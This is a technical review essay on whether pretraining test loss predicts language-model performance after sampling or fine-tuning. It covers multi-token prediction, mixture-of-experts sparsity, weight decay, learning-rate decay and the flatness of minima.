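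Nakamura and colleagues suggest that reasoning needs a lot of computation per token, which a larger k provides. They also took a model with 128 experts, trained with k = 2, and raised k only when it answered questions. Doubling k sometimes improved single answers, but the original setting gave the best results with voting, so extra computation at answer time was evidently not enough. This doesn't rule out their explanation, because a model trained to combine two experts has had no chance to learn to combine four.

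### Learning rate and initialisation

A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to the usual question in a scaling study, because the architecture stays the same and only the training recipe changes. The team trained models with 16 experts and k = 2 at two widths, varying the peak learning rate, the initialisation of the output layer and a small constant in AdamW. At equal training loss, lower learning rates and smaller initial values gave better accuracy on reasoning benchmarks, while scores on memorisation benchmarks hardly changed.

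Hernandez and colleagues would have missed an effect of this kind in their transfer study, but the evidence for the effect is thin. The paper that reports it shows one set of plots without a table of scores, and reports no repeated seeds. It matches models on training loss, not held-out loss. A lower learning rate may also need more steps to reach a given loss, so the matched models may differ in how much text they processed as well as in learning rate.

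The paper's explanation is also hard to follow. The team measured how sharply the models' predictions respond to small parameter changes, and found that higher learning rates led to flatter solutions, which respond less. They describe this as consistent with earlier work in which flatter solutions generalise better. But in their own experiment, the models trained at lower learning rates had sharper solutions and did better on reasoning.

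Nakamura and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that the effect of sparsity persists after controlling for the learning rate, but the experiment can't show that because it never varied the number of experts. The main sweep used a single peak learning rate, 0.0004, for every model. If the best learning rate for reasoning depends on the number of experts, some of the decline in the sparsest models could come from a poorly chosen learning rate. Repeating part of the sweep at two or three learning rates would show whether it does.

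### Multi-token prediction

An ordinary language model learns to predict only the next token at each position. In multi-token prediction, it also learns to predict tokens further ahead. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, built models with a shared trunk, which does most of the processing, and n output heads that each predict a different future token. They trained the models on the sum of the heads' cross-entropies and removed one trunk layer for each extra head to keep the number of parameters equal. Generation requires only the next-token head, so these models can generate text exactly as an ordinary model does.

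They argue that this training puts more weight on the tokens that decide an answer. Suppose a text contains one difficult choice, and the next few tokens all follow from it. A model with four heads predicts the choice from one, two, three and four positions back. Any prediction of the following tokens that it makes before seeing the choice also depends on guessing the choice correctly. In total, n(n+1)/2 = 10 predictions depend on the choice, while an ordinary token affects only n = 4. The choice therefore counts 2.5 times as much as an ordinary token, whereas the two count equally in ordinary training. The calculation is for an idealised sequence, and they present it as an intuition about why the method might work.

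They trained models of six sizes on code and compared next-token training with four-token training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Parameters | MBPP pass@1, next-token | MBPP pass@1, four-token | HumanEval pass@100, next-token | HumanEval pass@100, four-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.8 | 1.0 | 10.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.6 billion | 4.7 | 3.0 | 16.7 | 15.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 6.8 | 7.4 | 24.3 | 22.5 |
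| 3 billion | 11.1 | 12.7 | 29.8 | 33.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9 | 26.0 | 51.7 | 58.5 |
| 13 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 | 56.0 | 63.5 |

Four-token training hurt the two smallest models and helped the three largest. The two largest also trained on 210 billion tokens instead of 91 billion, so the extra data may explain part of the trend. The paper's error bars come from resampling the benchmark problems and don't include seed noise.

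Gloeckle and colleagues do not report the next-token loss of these models, so their results show that the training objective changes pass rates, but not whether test loss would have missed the change. They also report likelihood-scored benchmarks for 7-billion-parameter models trained on ordinary language. Two-token training made no difference to the average score, and four-token training lowered it slightly. They concluded that such benchmarks are a poor measure of a model's ability to generate text.

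The new method did not always do better on generated answers either. On GSM8K, the two-token model beat the next-token model after 200 billion training tokens but lost to it after 500 billion, and the four-token model was worse both times. The team suggests that predicting further ahead helps a model learn step-by-step reasoning from limited data but hurts performance once the model has learned it. Stopping at 200 billion tokens would have led to the opposite conclusion about two-token training, even with a sampled benchmark.

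A follow-up, *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, October 2026), reports the missing loss. Teoh trained models of four sizes on 31.5 billion tokens of educational web text, with and without three extra heads. Here the extra heads were added to the full trunk, so multi-token training used about 26 per cent more computation per token at the largest size. Even so, the multi-token models had higher next-token loss at every size. The paper reports perplexity, so the loss differences in nats come from taking logarithms. The accuracy columns show the average over eight likelihood-scored tests.

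| Parameters | Extra next-token loss from multi-token training | Accuracy, next-token | Accuracy, multi-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 million | 0.048 nats | 47.4% | 46.8% |
| 332 million | 0.040 nats | 50.8% | 50.4% |
| 689 million | 0.034 nats | 54.8% | 54.5% |
| 1.2 billion | 0.030 nats | 56.8% | 56.8% |

According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, a next-token model of this size would need roughly 30 per cent more compute to lower its loss by 0.030 nats, the penalty for multi-token prediction. This is only a rough guide because the formula was fitted to different data. Anyone choosing between the two methods by test loss would reject multi-token prediction, and would find no reason to reconsider in the likelihood-scored tests.

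Teoh measured pass@k only for the largest models, and only after removing the extra heads and fine-tuning on Python. On HumanEval, pass@64 was 40.9 per cent for the multi-token model and 39.0 for the next-token model, a difference of about three problems. On MBPP, the scores were 59.8 and 58.8. In mathematics, the multi-token model did slightly better on GSM8K and slightly worse on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. Teoh doesn't mention repeated seeds, so these results are weak evidence that the model with the higher test loss gives better answers.

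Teoh also explains why the loss goes up. Let p be the probabilities that an extra head gives for a future token, and x the token that actually comes, written as a 1 for that token and 0 for all others. Let q be the model's own next-token prediction for the same position, which it makes later with more text to go on. The error that training passes back to the head is p − x, multiplied by the weights of the output layer, and it splits exactly into two parts:

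p − x = (p − q) + (q − x)

The first part pulls the head towards the model's own better-informed prediction. The second part doesn't depend on the head's prediction, and much of it is random because only one of several possible tokens came next. Teoh found that the second part made up about 80 per cent of the training signal from the extra heads to the trunk, and that steps in its direction raised the next-token loss.

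Removing that part gives Soft-MTP, which in the largest model cut the loss penalty from 0.030 to 0.016 nats and raised HumanEval pass@64 to 43.9 per cent. Test loss therefore ranked the two forms of multi-token prediction correctly. But it ranked ordinary next-token training above both, although that model had the lowest pass@64 on HumanEval and MBPP. Test loss can correctly reflect an improvement to one method and still be misleading about which method to choose.

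Teoh reports loss for models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, where the gains in pass@k are small and come after fine-tuning, but Gloeckle and colleagues found their clearest gains in models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, for which they report no loss. In Teoh's experiments the loss penalty shrinks as models grow, and it might be close to zero at 13 billion parameters. In that case test loss would still miss the benefit, but it would no longer make the better model look worse.

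### The number of attention heads

Attention lets each token in a transformer draw on earlier ones. The model runs several attention heads in parallel, and each can focus on different tokens. (These are unrelated to the output heads in multi-token prediction.) In its 2025 technical report on GLM-4.5, the Chinese company Zhipu AI says it gave the model 2.5 times as many attention heads as usual. The extra heads did not improve training loss, but they consistently improved results on reasoning benchmarks such as MMLU and BBH.

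MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, so researchers can score it by likelihood. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and models usually write out their answers to it. So the finding is partly about likelihood-scored benchmarks, and it suggests that training loss can miss a difference that can be detected without sampling. The GLM-4.5 report states the result in one sentence and gives no scores for the models it compared, so readers can't judge how large or reliable the effect was.

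For their next model, the developers switched to the form of attention that DeepSeek-V3 uses, cut the number of heads by a third, and widened each head from 192 to 256 dimensions (*GLM-5*, 2026). Their stated reason was that DeepSeek had chosen DeepSeek-V3's number of heads to suit one chip, the H800, and that this number was inappropriate for other hardware. The change is not evidence against the original observation, but it shows that other considerations can outweigh it.

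Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention*, decided against using more attention heads because of the loss. They doubled the heads in three kinds of attention, using models with 2.9 billion parameters trained on 98 billion tokens, and shrank the feed-forward networks to keep the total parameter count the same. Loss went up in all three cases and perplexity did not improve. They concluded that doubling the heads brought no measurable gain in performance, and used the normal number in their other experiments.

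They may well have been right. Their models were much smaller than GLM-4.5, and they shrank the feed-forward networks to make room for the extra heads. But if the GLM-4.5 observation holds more generally, loss would not show the benefit of extra heads. Running the models with doubled heads on a reasoning benchmark would have been a more direct test.

Perplexity and benchmark accuracy also gave different rankings in the main results of Liu and colleagues, who compared eleven kinds of attention on seven text collections and seven likelihood-scored benchmarks of common sense. The design with the worst average perplexity had the fourth-best average accuracy, but the average accuracies were all within 1.3 percentage points of each other, so this ranking could easily be noise.

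### A case from diffusion models

Lower loss does not always mean better samples in diffusion models either. These models generate data by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Their loss measures how well they remove noise added to real examples. In *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems*, Schaipp (2025) trained a small diffusion model, with about 23 million parameters, to generate simulated fluid flows, using three random seeds for each setting.

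Schaipp compared schedules for lowering the learning rate during training. One held the rate constant until the last 20 per cent of the run, then lowered it. With a well-chosen peak learning rate, its validation loss was as low as that of the more gradual cosine schedule. But at the learning rate that gave the lowest loss, the generated flows looked worse than those from models trained with gradual decay. A third schedule, which lowered the rate with the square root of time, had a higher loss but produced flows of more consistent quality. Schaipp suspects that sample quality depends on the whole course of training and not just on the final loss, but leaves the question open.

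The comparison uses repeated seeds, which the language-model studies lack, but Schaipp judged the flows by eye and gives no numerical score for their quality. The loss is also not cross-entropy. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often such a mismatch occurs in language models, but it makes it less likely that the problem is limited to text.

### Was it the sampling or the choice of text?

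A sampled benchmark differs from test loss in two ways. It uses different text, such as school mathematics instead of a general mixture, and it makes the model generate its own answer. Either change could reveal a difference between models, but changing only the text, by measuring loss on the benchmark's text, takes much less compute.

In the mixture-of-experts study, measuring loss on different text was enough to reveal the problem. When models had too many experts, their loss on reference answers got worse for GSM8K, GSM-Plus, HumanEval and MBPP. Scoring GSM8K's 1,319 reference solutions would have revealed this, while the voting experiment needed 168,832 generated answers for each model. That experiment also showed that voting doesn't remove the problem, which no loss could have shown.

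It is also unsurprising that the decline didn't show up in the overall validation loss, since mathematics made up only about a quarter of the corpus. If the loss on mathematical text rose by 0.020 nats, a fall of 0.007 nats on everything else would offset it. Alternatively, the loss on mathematical text as a whole may have kept falling while performance got worse only on problems like those in GSM8K. Separate validation losses for each source would distinguish these possibilities, but Nakamura and colleagues report only one for the whole mixture.

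Loss on reference answers may reveal a problem but still not be precise enough to choose a design. The number of experts that gives the lowest loss on written solutions doesn't necessarily give the highest accuracy, although Schaeffer and colleagues found the likelihood of reference solutions useful for predicting pass@k. Nakamura and colleagues discuss only accuracy for the learning-rate experiment, so it's unclear whether loss on reference answers would have revealed the same problem there.

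Among the language-model cases, multi-token prediction is the best candidate for a difference that only samples reveal. Next-token loss got worse and likelihood-scored benchmarks showed no gain, but the models did better when they wrote programs. Multi-token prediction may improve a few decisive choices and slightly worsen the rest, in which case even the loss on reference programs could rise while more of the generated programs work. Neither Gloeckle and colleagues nor Teoh report that loss, so nobody has checked. HumanEval includes a written solution to each problem, and scoring those solutions under both kinds of model would take very little compute.

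The attention-head result doesn't show that sampling is needed, because one of its two named benchmarks is multiple choice. In the diffusion experiment, looking at samples revealed the problem, and Schaipp reports no other measure that would have done so.

Generation should matter most when models differ in how they continue from their own mistakes. To isolate that effect in pretrained language models, a study would have to compare models with the same test loss and the same reference-answer loss but different pass rates. None of these experiments includes such a comparison.

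## Can a model with worse test loss be better after fine-tuning?

A model with worse test loss can be better after fine-tuning. Researchers have produced such models by changing only the weight decay or the learning-rate schedule in pretraining. The advantage after fine-tuning is usually small, around one point on an average of several benchmarks, and the researchers don't report repeating any pretraining run in their main experiments. The differences in test loss can be large, though. In one comparison, the model that did better after fine-tuning had a test loss 0.127 nats higher before fine-tuning.

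Test loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives to text, whereas fine-tuning changes the parameters that produce them. Many different parameter settings can produce nearly the same probabilities. Two models with no excess loss would therefore have to give equally good answers before fine-tuning, but they could still respond differently to it. A pretrained model's ability to learn from further training is usually called its plasticity.

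### Equal loss, different results

In the cleanest demonstration, Liu, Xie and colleagues (*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, 2022) trained models on artificial text until their loss was almost as low as it could be, then tested them on classification tasks. They generated the text themselves so that they would know the lowest possible loss. Some came from a random grammar, for which the minimum was 3.196 nats, some from a hidden Markov model (a chain of hidden states that emit words), and some from OPT, a family of language models. The models learned to fill in hidden tokens from the words on both sides rather than to predict the next token.

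Accuracy on the classification tasks kept rising when training continued after the loss had levelled off, and larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. In another experiment, the team added a training objective meant to make models worse at later tasks without raising their loss, and these models did worse than normally trained ones. This shows only what is possible, because nobody would add such an objective by accident. Training for longer and using a larger model, however, are ordinary choices in a scaling study.

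The differences remained when the team froze each model's parameters and trained only a linear classifier on its internal representations (a linear probe). A probe on the representations even did better than a probe on the true probabilities. The representations therefore made useful information easier for a linear classifier to use than perfect predictions would.

These models had at most 730 million parameters, and none of the tests required them to generate answers. Getting this close to the minimum loss on real text took too much compute, so the experiment shows that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal results, but not how often real models differ.

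### Flat and sharp minima

Liu and colleagues explain the differences by the shape of the loss around the trained parameters. A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly as the parameters move away from it, and sharp if it rises quickly. Suppose we change each parameter i by a small amount e_i. Near a minimum, the loss rises by about

½ · Σ H_ij · e_i · e_j

where the sum runs over all pairs of parameters and H_ij is the second derivative of the loss with respect to parameters i and j. The table of all these derivatives is called the Hessian. If the changes are independent random noise with variance s², the terms for different parameters cancel on average, and the expected rise is

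½ · s² · (H_11 + H_22 + H_33 + …)

The sum in brackets is the trace of the Hessian, a common measure of sharpness. For a model with a single parameter and a second derivative of 4, moving the parameter by 0.1 adds 0.02 nats to the loss. For another model with a second derivative of 400, the same move adds 2 nats. The two models could have the same test loss before the move.

Liu and colleagues found that, among models with the same loss, those at flatter minima did better on the later tasks. They also proved that the noise from training on small batches pushes plain stochastic gradient descent towards flatter minima once the loss has reached its lowest value. This could explain why training continued to help after the loss stopped falling.

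Flatness could help fine-tuning because a model at a flat minimum loses less of what it learned when its parameters move. But a linear probe doesn't change the model's parameters, so the probe results need another explanation. For an artificial language of nested brackets, the team proved that the flattest of the models with good loss also learns the most useful features. They expect a proof for more general cases to need new mathematics.

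### Weight decay

Most developers who publish their settings use a weight decay of 0.1. At each step, AdamW shrinks every parameter by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0004 and a weight decay of 0.1, that fraction is 0.004 per cent, so the contribution of any one update fades to 37 per cent of its original size after 25,000 steps. With a weight decay of 1.0 at the same learning rate, this takes 2,500 steps.

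Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, compared 38 pretrained models in five groups, changing only the weight decay within each group. They fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks, six of which required written-out reasoning about subjects such as mathematics and medicine. For mathematics, one training set had 395,000 worked problems, and the test had 6,209 problems from GSM8K and MATH. They scored each model's answer under greedy decoding (always picking the most likely token), the most common of 16 sampled answers, and whether any of 16 sampled answers was correct (pass@16). They also used a separate model to rate the solutions' quality.

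The table compares the weight decay that gave the lowest test loss with the one that gave the best average on the six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

| Models | Training tokens per parameter | Weight decays tried in pretraining | Lowest test loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
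| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 11 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the weight decay that worked best after fine-tuning was higher than the one that gave the lowest loss. The 4-billion-parameter group was unlikely to show a difference because the only values tried were 0, 0.1 and 1.0.

The conflict is clearest in the group with 140 tokens per parameter. Weight decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 gave test losses of 2.6088, 2.6208 and 2.7064 nats, yet the models with 0.3 and 1.0 did noticeably better after fine-tuning than the model with the default of 0.1. Han and colleagues show the fine-tuned accuracies only in graphs, so the exact size of the advantage is unclear. Before fine-tuning, the three models averaged 61, 60 and 56 per cent accuracy on five likelihood-scored benchmarks. The model with a weight decay of 1.0 therefore started 0.098 nats and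 five percentage points behind the default, but did better on written reasoning after fine-tuning.

The team measured plasticity by the final score on a task, not by how much the score improved. A model that was already good at the task would count as more plastic even if it learned nothing. This is unlikely for the model with a weight decay of 1.0 because its scores before fine-tuning were low, although those scores came from different benchmarks than the reasoning tasks.

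Greater weight decay also helped when the team fine-tuned on the five likelihood-scored benchmarks and measured accuracy without generating text. So in this case, detecting the effect required fine-tuning but not sampling.

### How strong is the weight-decay evidence?

Han and colleagues warn that the correlations between test loss and fine-tuned accuracy are only suggestive, because each comparison has at most ten models. Leaving out one model can change a correlation's sign. They argue that their main conclusion needs only individual cases in which the model with the higher loss did better after fine-tuning. They are right, but the difference in each case has to be larger than seed noise, and they don't report repeating any pretraining run with a different seed.

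The baseline in the 140-token group, the model with a weight decay of 0.1, also came from an earlier project, while the team trained the other three models themselves. The paper lists the same settings for all four, but any unlisted difference between the baseline and the others would look like an effect of weight decay.

The fine-tuning settings might have happened to suit models with high weight decay. To check this, the team fine-tuned four of the models trained on 20 tokens per parameter on two of the reasoning datasets, using 27 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size. Higher weight decay in pretraining was still better, both on average and with the best combination for each model. They also pretrained nine models with three learning rates and found the same pattern. These checks make the general effect more credible, but at 20 tokens per parameter, raising the weight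 decay from 0.1 to 0.6 also lowers the test loss. The team didn't repeat the checks at 140 tokens per parameter, where the loss and the fine-tuned scores disagree most.

Han and colleagues suggest several reasons why weight decay might help. Linear classifiers could identify the topic or sentiment of a text more accurately from the internal representations of models with higher weight decay, so fine-tuning may have less left to learn. A weight decay of 1.0 also roughly halved the rank of the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which, so the model used fewer independent patterns. The gap between training and validation loss shrank too, a sign of less overfitting. They acknowledge that all of these are correlations, since nobody has, for example, changed the rank while holding the representations fixed.

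### Leaving out learning-rate decay

Nearly all developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining because this reliably reduces the loss. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compared models whose learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up with models whose rate decayed to a tenth of its peak or to zero. The models had 1 and 8 billion parameters. The decayed rates fell along a cosine curve, along a straight line, or after staying constant for three quarters of the run.

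They then fine-tuned every model on the same instructions, trying a range of learning rates for each. In some experiments they added mid-training, an intermediate stage on a smaller, higher-quality set of text. They also trained 1-billion-parameter models on 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times the usual ratio of data to parameters.

The model without decay had a higher test loss than the best decayed model in all six settings, but a higher average score after fine-tuning. The table gives its advantage over the decayed model with the lowest test loss, which a researcher choosing by loss would have picked, and over the decayed model that did best after fine-tuning.

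| Setting | Extra test loss without decay | Points gained over the lowest-loss model | Points gained over the best fine-tuned rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.071 nats | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 8 billion | 0.127 nats | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 billion, mid-training | 0.062 nats | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 8 billion, mid-training | 0.102 nats | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 nats | 1.1 | 0.7 |
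| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, mid-training | 0.055 nats | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Without mid-training, the average covers three tests, and only AlpacaEval is certainly a test of generated text. In AlpacaEval, the model writes replies to instructions, and another language model judges whether they are better than a reference model's. MMLU is multiple choice. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, has both generated and multiple-choice versions, and the paper doesn't specify which one the team used. For the smaller model, the gain of 0.3 points came from TruthfulQA, where the model without decay was 1.5 points ahead. It led by only 0.1 points on AlpacaEval and was 0.7 points behind on MMLU.

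After mid-training, the average includes four more benchmarks. GSM8K, BBH and DROP (a reading test with short answers) require the model to generate answers, while AGIEval consists mostly of multiple-choice exam questions.

With these tests included, the differences on individual benchmarks are much larger than the averages suggest, and they go in both directions. The 8-billion-parameter model without decay beat its best rival on GSM8K, 54.7 to 47.3 per cent, and on DROP, 36.4 to 29.9. But it was behind on AlpacaEval, 64.1 to 69.7, and on MMLU, 42.9 to 49.5. In the longest training runs, the average gain of 1.4 points comes mainly from GSM8K, where the scores were 30.3 and 22.3 per cent. Without GSM8K, the gain would be under 0.4 points.

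Two of the 8-billion-parameter models allow a more direct comparison, because they differed only in whether the learning rate decayed during mid-training. Both had a constant rate throughout pretraining. The model with decay had a lower loss, 1.907 nats against 2.009, and scored slightly higher on GSM8K before fine-tuning, 53.9 per cent against 52.8. After fine-tuning, it scored 34.5 per cent, while the model without decay scored 54.7. The prompts contained eight worked examples before fine-tuning and one afterwards, so the drop from 53.9 to 34.5 may not all be due to fine-tuning. But both models had the same prompts at each stage, so their scores can be compared with each other. Running a sampled benchmark before fine-tuning would not have revealed the 20-point difference afterwards.

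Yano and colleagues used the AlpacaEval score to choose the fine-tuning learning rate for every schedule. Using the same criterion throughout is fair, but a rate that suits AlpacaEval may reduce mathematical ability more in one model than in another. Some of the GSM8K differences could come from this choice.

They attribute this to flatness. Measured by the trace of the Hessian, the decayed 1-billion-parameter models were two to three times as sharp as the one without decay, and sharper models did worse after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.71. With only seven models, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

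The fine-tuning schedule also lowered the learning rate to zero, so the model trained at a constant rate may just have received its decay later. This would be a simpler explanation for why its higher loss did so little harm, but it wouldn't explain why the model ended up ahead.

### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Longer pretraining reliably lowers test loss, but it can also make a model harder to fine-tune. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMo-1B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. Its benchmark scores before fine-tuning kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on instructions, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 per cent worse on AlpacaEval than the one at 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent worse on several likelihood-scored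 benchmarks. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint was no better than the one at 1.5 trillion.

Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. However, the smaller model's decline began at roughly 2,500 tokens per parameter, and these models reached at most about 430, so they may not have been trained for long enough.

All the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had a lower learning rate as well as more training. To separate the two effects, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the parameters, which is close to a direct test of flatness. The same amount of noise raised the loss more in models that had trained for longer. With enough noise, the loss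 of the noisy models first fell and then rose as training length increased, even though the loss without noise kept falling.

A simplified model shows why this might happen. Suppose a network is the product of two d-by-d matrices and learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the squared error by σ². It also gives the noise a new direction in which to do damage. If the noise in each parameter has variance g², the net change in the error of the disturbed network is at least

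2·d·g²·σ − σ²

which is positive whenever σ is less than 2·d·g². With d = 100 and g = 0.05, this threshold is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 0.3 then reduces the error by 0.09 without noise, but adds 0.15 through greater sensitivity, so the disturbed network gets worse by 0.06. Later features are weaker, and each one past the threshold does further harm.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights less randomly than adding noise does, and a lower learning rate limits the damage. So the team also fine-tuned the small models on six datasets and picked the best learning rate for each. With four of the datasets, including GSM8K and Python code, longer pretraining eventually led to worse loss on ordinary web text after fine-tuning. With two classification datasets, even the loss on the fine-tuning task itself got worse. In these experiments, loss measured after fine-tuning was enough to reveal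 the problem.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, by Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), traces the problem to learning-rate decay. Near a minimum with second derivative h, which measures its sharpness, a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate r multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − r·h. The distance shrinks only if h is less than 2/r, so training can't settle in a sharper minimum. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth raises this limit tenfold and lets training move into much sharper regions. Rofin and colleagues note that nobody has proved this for language models, which are trained with noisy batches and optimizers that adapt to curvature, but other studies have found that sharpness rises as the learning rate falls.

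This fits the results of Yano and colleagues, but it can't easily explain all of Springer's. The learning rate fell to zero in all the small models, yet the longer runs were more sensitive. Perhaps the number of steps at a low rate matters as well as the final rate.

Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters at several learning rates. At the same loss on the fine-tuning data, models trained at higher rates had lost more of their general ability, as measured by six other tasks. Rofin and colleagues call sharp, overtrained models more "plastic" because these learn new things and forget old ones more readily, whereas Han and colleagues call a model plastic if it does well on the new task.

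### Temporary weight decay

Test loss can also mislead when researchers measure it too early. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (November 2026) applied weight decay for only part of pretraining. They used Muon, an optimizer that keeps the size of its updates to each weight matrix roughly constant. When they switched weight decay off after 44 per cent of the run, their 1.4-billion-parameter model had a loss 0.26 nats higher than in a run without weight decay. Its loss fell below the other run's after 73 per cent of training and ended 0.028 nats lower.

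They didn't fine-tune any models, so this result concerns further pretraining. They did compare accuracy on five zero-shot tests, none of which requires a written-out solution. At 405 million and 1.4 billion parameters, models with early weight decay were within 0.11 points of models with a constant weight decay of 0.01, on average. At the larger size, early decay had lowered the loss by 0.030 nats, so a clear improvement in loss brought almost none in accuracy. (A constant weight decay of 0.003 gave a lower loss than 0.01 at that size, but the paper reports no accuracy for it.)

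The results were different at 3.4 billion parameters, where the best schedule with early decay scored 66.9 per cent and the best constant setting scored 65.7. One early schedule applied weight decay for 2,800 updates, and another applied slightly weaker decay for about 29,000. Their final losses were almost the same, at 2.4781 and 2.4782 nats, but their average accuracies were 66.0 and 66.9 per cent. With one run per schedule, this accuracy gap may be only seed noise.

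The study also suggests another possible explanation for Han and colleagues' results, though probably not a complete one. Early weight decay left the weights smaller, so later updates of about the same size changed them by a larger proportion. Arefin and colleagues trained models without weight decay and rescaled their weight matrices to these smaller sizes partway through. This recovered 96 per cent of the improvement in final loss at 162 million parameters and 91 per cent at 405 million. Larger relative updates might help fine-tuning in the same way. If they were the whole explanation, a higher learning rate in fine-tuning should have helped the models with low weight decay catch up, but those models stayed behind even when Han and colleagues tried rates up to six times their usual one.

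### Does flatness explain the results?

Most of this evidence for flatness is correlational, but *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) changed sharpness deliberately, using an optimizer called SAM that looks for parameters whose neighbours also have low loss. SAM reduced forgetting in fine-tuning even though it did not always improve the pretraining loss. Higher peak learning rates and shorter learning-rate decay periods had a similar effect. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, using SAM for a short stage of mid-training was enough to reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on two mathematics datasets and one general instruction dataset. It did not help with a music dataset, and the reason is unclear.

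This supports flatness as an explanation for the learning-rate results. The explanation is much less certain for weight decay, because the trace of the Hessian depends on the scale of the weights. For example, suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and its loss is (uv − 1)². With u = v = 1, the loss is zero and the trace is 4. With u = 10 and v = 0.1, the network computes the same function, but the trace is about 200. Scale matters in transformers too, because many of their layers normalise their values. If halving all the weights in such a layer leaves its output unchanged, the layer's contribution to the trace becomes four times as large. Higher weight decay could therefore make a model look sharper while improving its results after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues don't report sharpness, so their experiment doesn't test the flatness explanation.

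The mixture-of-experts models trained by Nakamura and colleagues seem to contradict the flatness explanation, since at equal training loss higher learning rates gave flatter solutions but worse reasoning. However, those models answered the reasoning problems without any fine-tuning, so their parameters hadn't changed. The result is evidence against the broad claim that flatter models are better at everything, but it doesn't conflict with the narrower claim that they lose less performance when further training changes their parameters. The narrower claim is enough to explain the results of Yano and Springer. Explaining the linear-probe results of Liu and colleagues takes a broader claim, but those models were small and trained on artificial text.

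Fine-tuning the mixture-of-experts models on the same reasoning problems would test the narrower claim. If it is right, the models trained at higher learning rates should forget less and might catch up with or overtake the others.

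## When is test loss a reliable guide on its own?

Test loss is a reliable guide when researchers compare models trained on the same data with the same recipe, and the losses are far apart. For such models, as far as anyone has measured, a pretrained model's size and training length affect its answers only through the loss. Some researchers argue that loss is also enough for comparing optimizers and architectures if the data stays the same, but most of their evidence comes from tests in which the models didn't generate answers.

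### Models of different sizes on one curve

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) asked whether a large model stopped early in training does as well on benchmarks as a smaller model trained on more text to the same loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints from throughout training on 12 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the three models' scores fell on the same curve when plotted against training loss.

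They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Each run completed its own learning-rate schedule, so the short runs were not unfinished versions of the long ones. The scores again largely fell on a single curve.

Four of the benchmarks required the models to write answers to trivia questions or GSM8K problems, each in English and Chinese. This makes the study the best evidence that equal loss means equally good generated answers, but the evidence is weaker for reasoning than for trivia. GSM8K scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and the 28 smaller models never clearly exceeded that level. The shared curve relating loss to GSM8K scores therefore comes from only three training runs, all with the same recipe.

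The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 for English trivia and −0.975 for GSM8K. Loss falls and scores rise during almost any training run, so these strong correlations are partly expected. The overlap between the three models' curves is stronger evidence that loss predicts scores.

Du and colleagues also took the losses and scores of Meta's four LLaMA models from Meta's published figures. Most of the points fell on one curve, but the largest model, LLaMA-65B, did worse than smaller models with the same loss until its loss fell to 1.8 nats. That period covers only the first 10 per cent of its training tokens, and Meta may have smoothed the published curves, which would distort the early points most. Du and colleagues couldn't check this without the checkpoints.

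Du and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test different architectures or training algorithms. Liu, Xie and colleagues had found that models with the same loss could differ on later tasks, but Du and colleagues object that their theory applies only to models close to the lowest possible loss, and that large language models are nowhere near it. That is a fair criticism of the theory, but Han and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they varied weight decay in models trained on ordinary text.

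### Predicting one loss from another

Another line of work compares a model's losses on different texts. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six datasets, one of them entirely code. They found that a model's loss on one text predicts its loss on another through a shifted power law:

L_y = K · (L_x − E_x)^c + E_y

Here L_x could be a model's loss on held-out web text and L_y its loss on the correct answers to a benchmark. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that any model trained on this dataset could reach on the two texts, and K and c are fitted constants.

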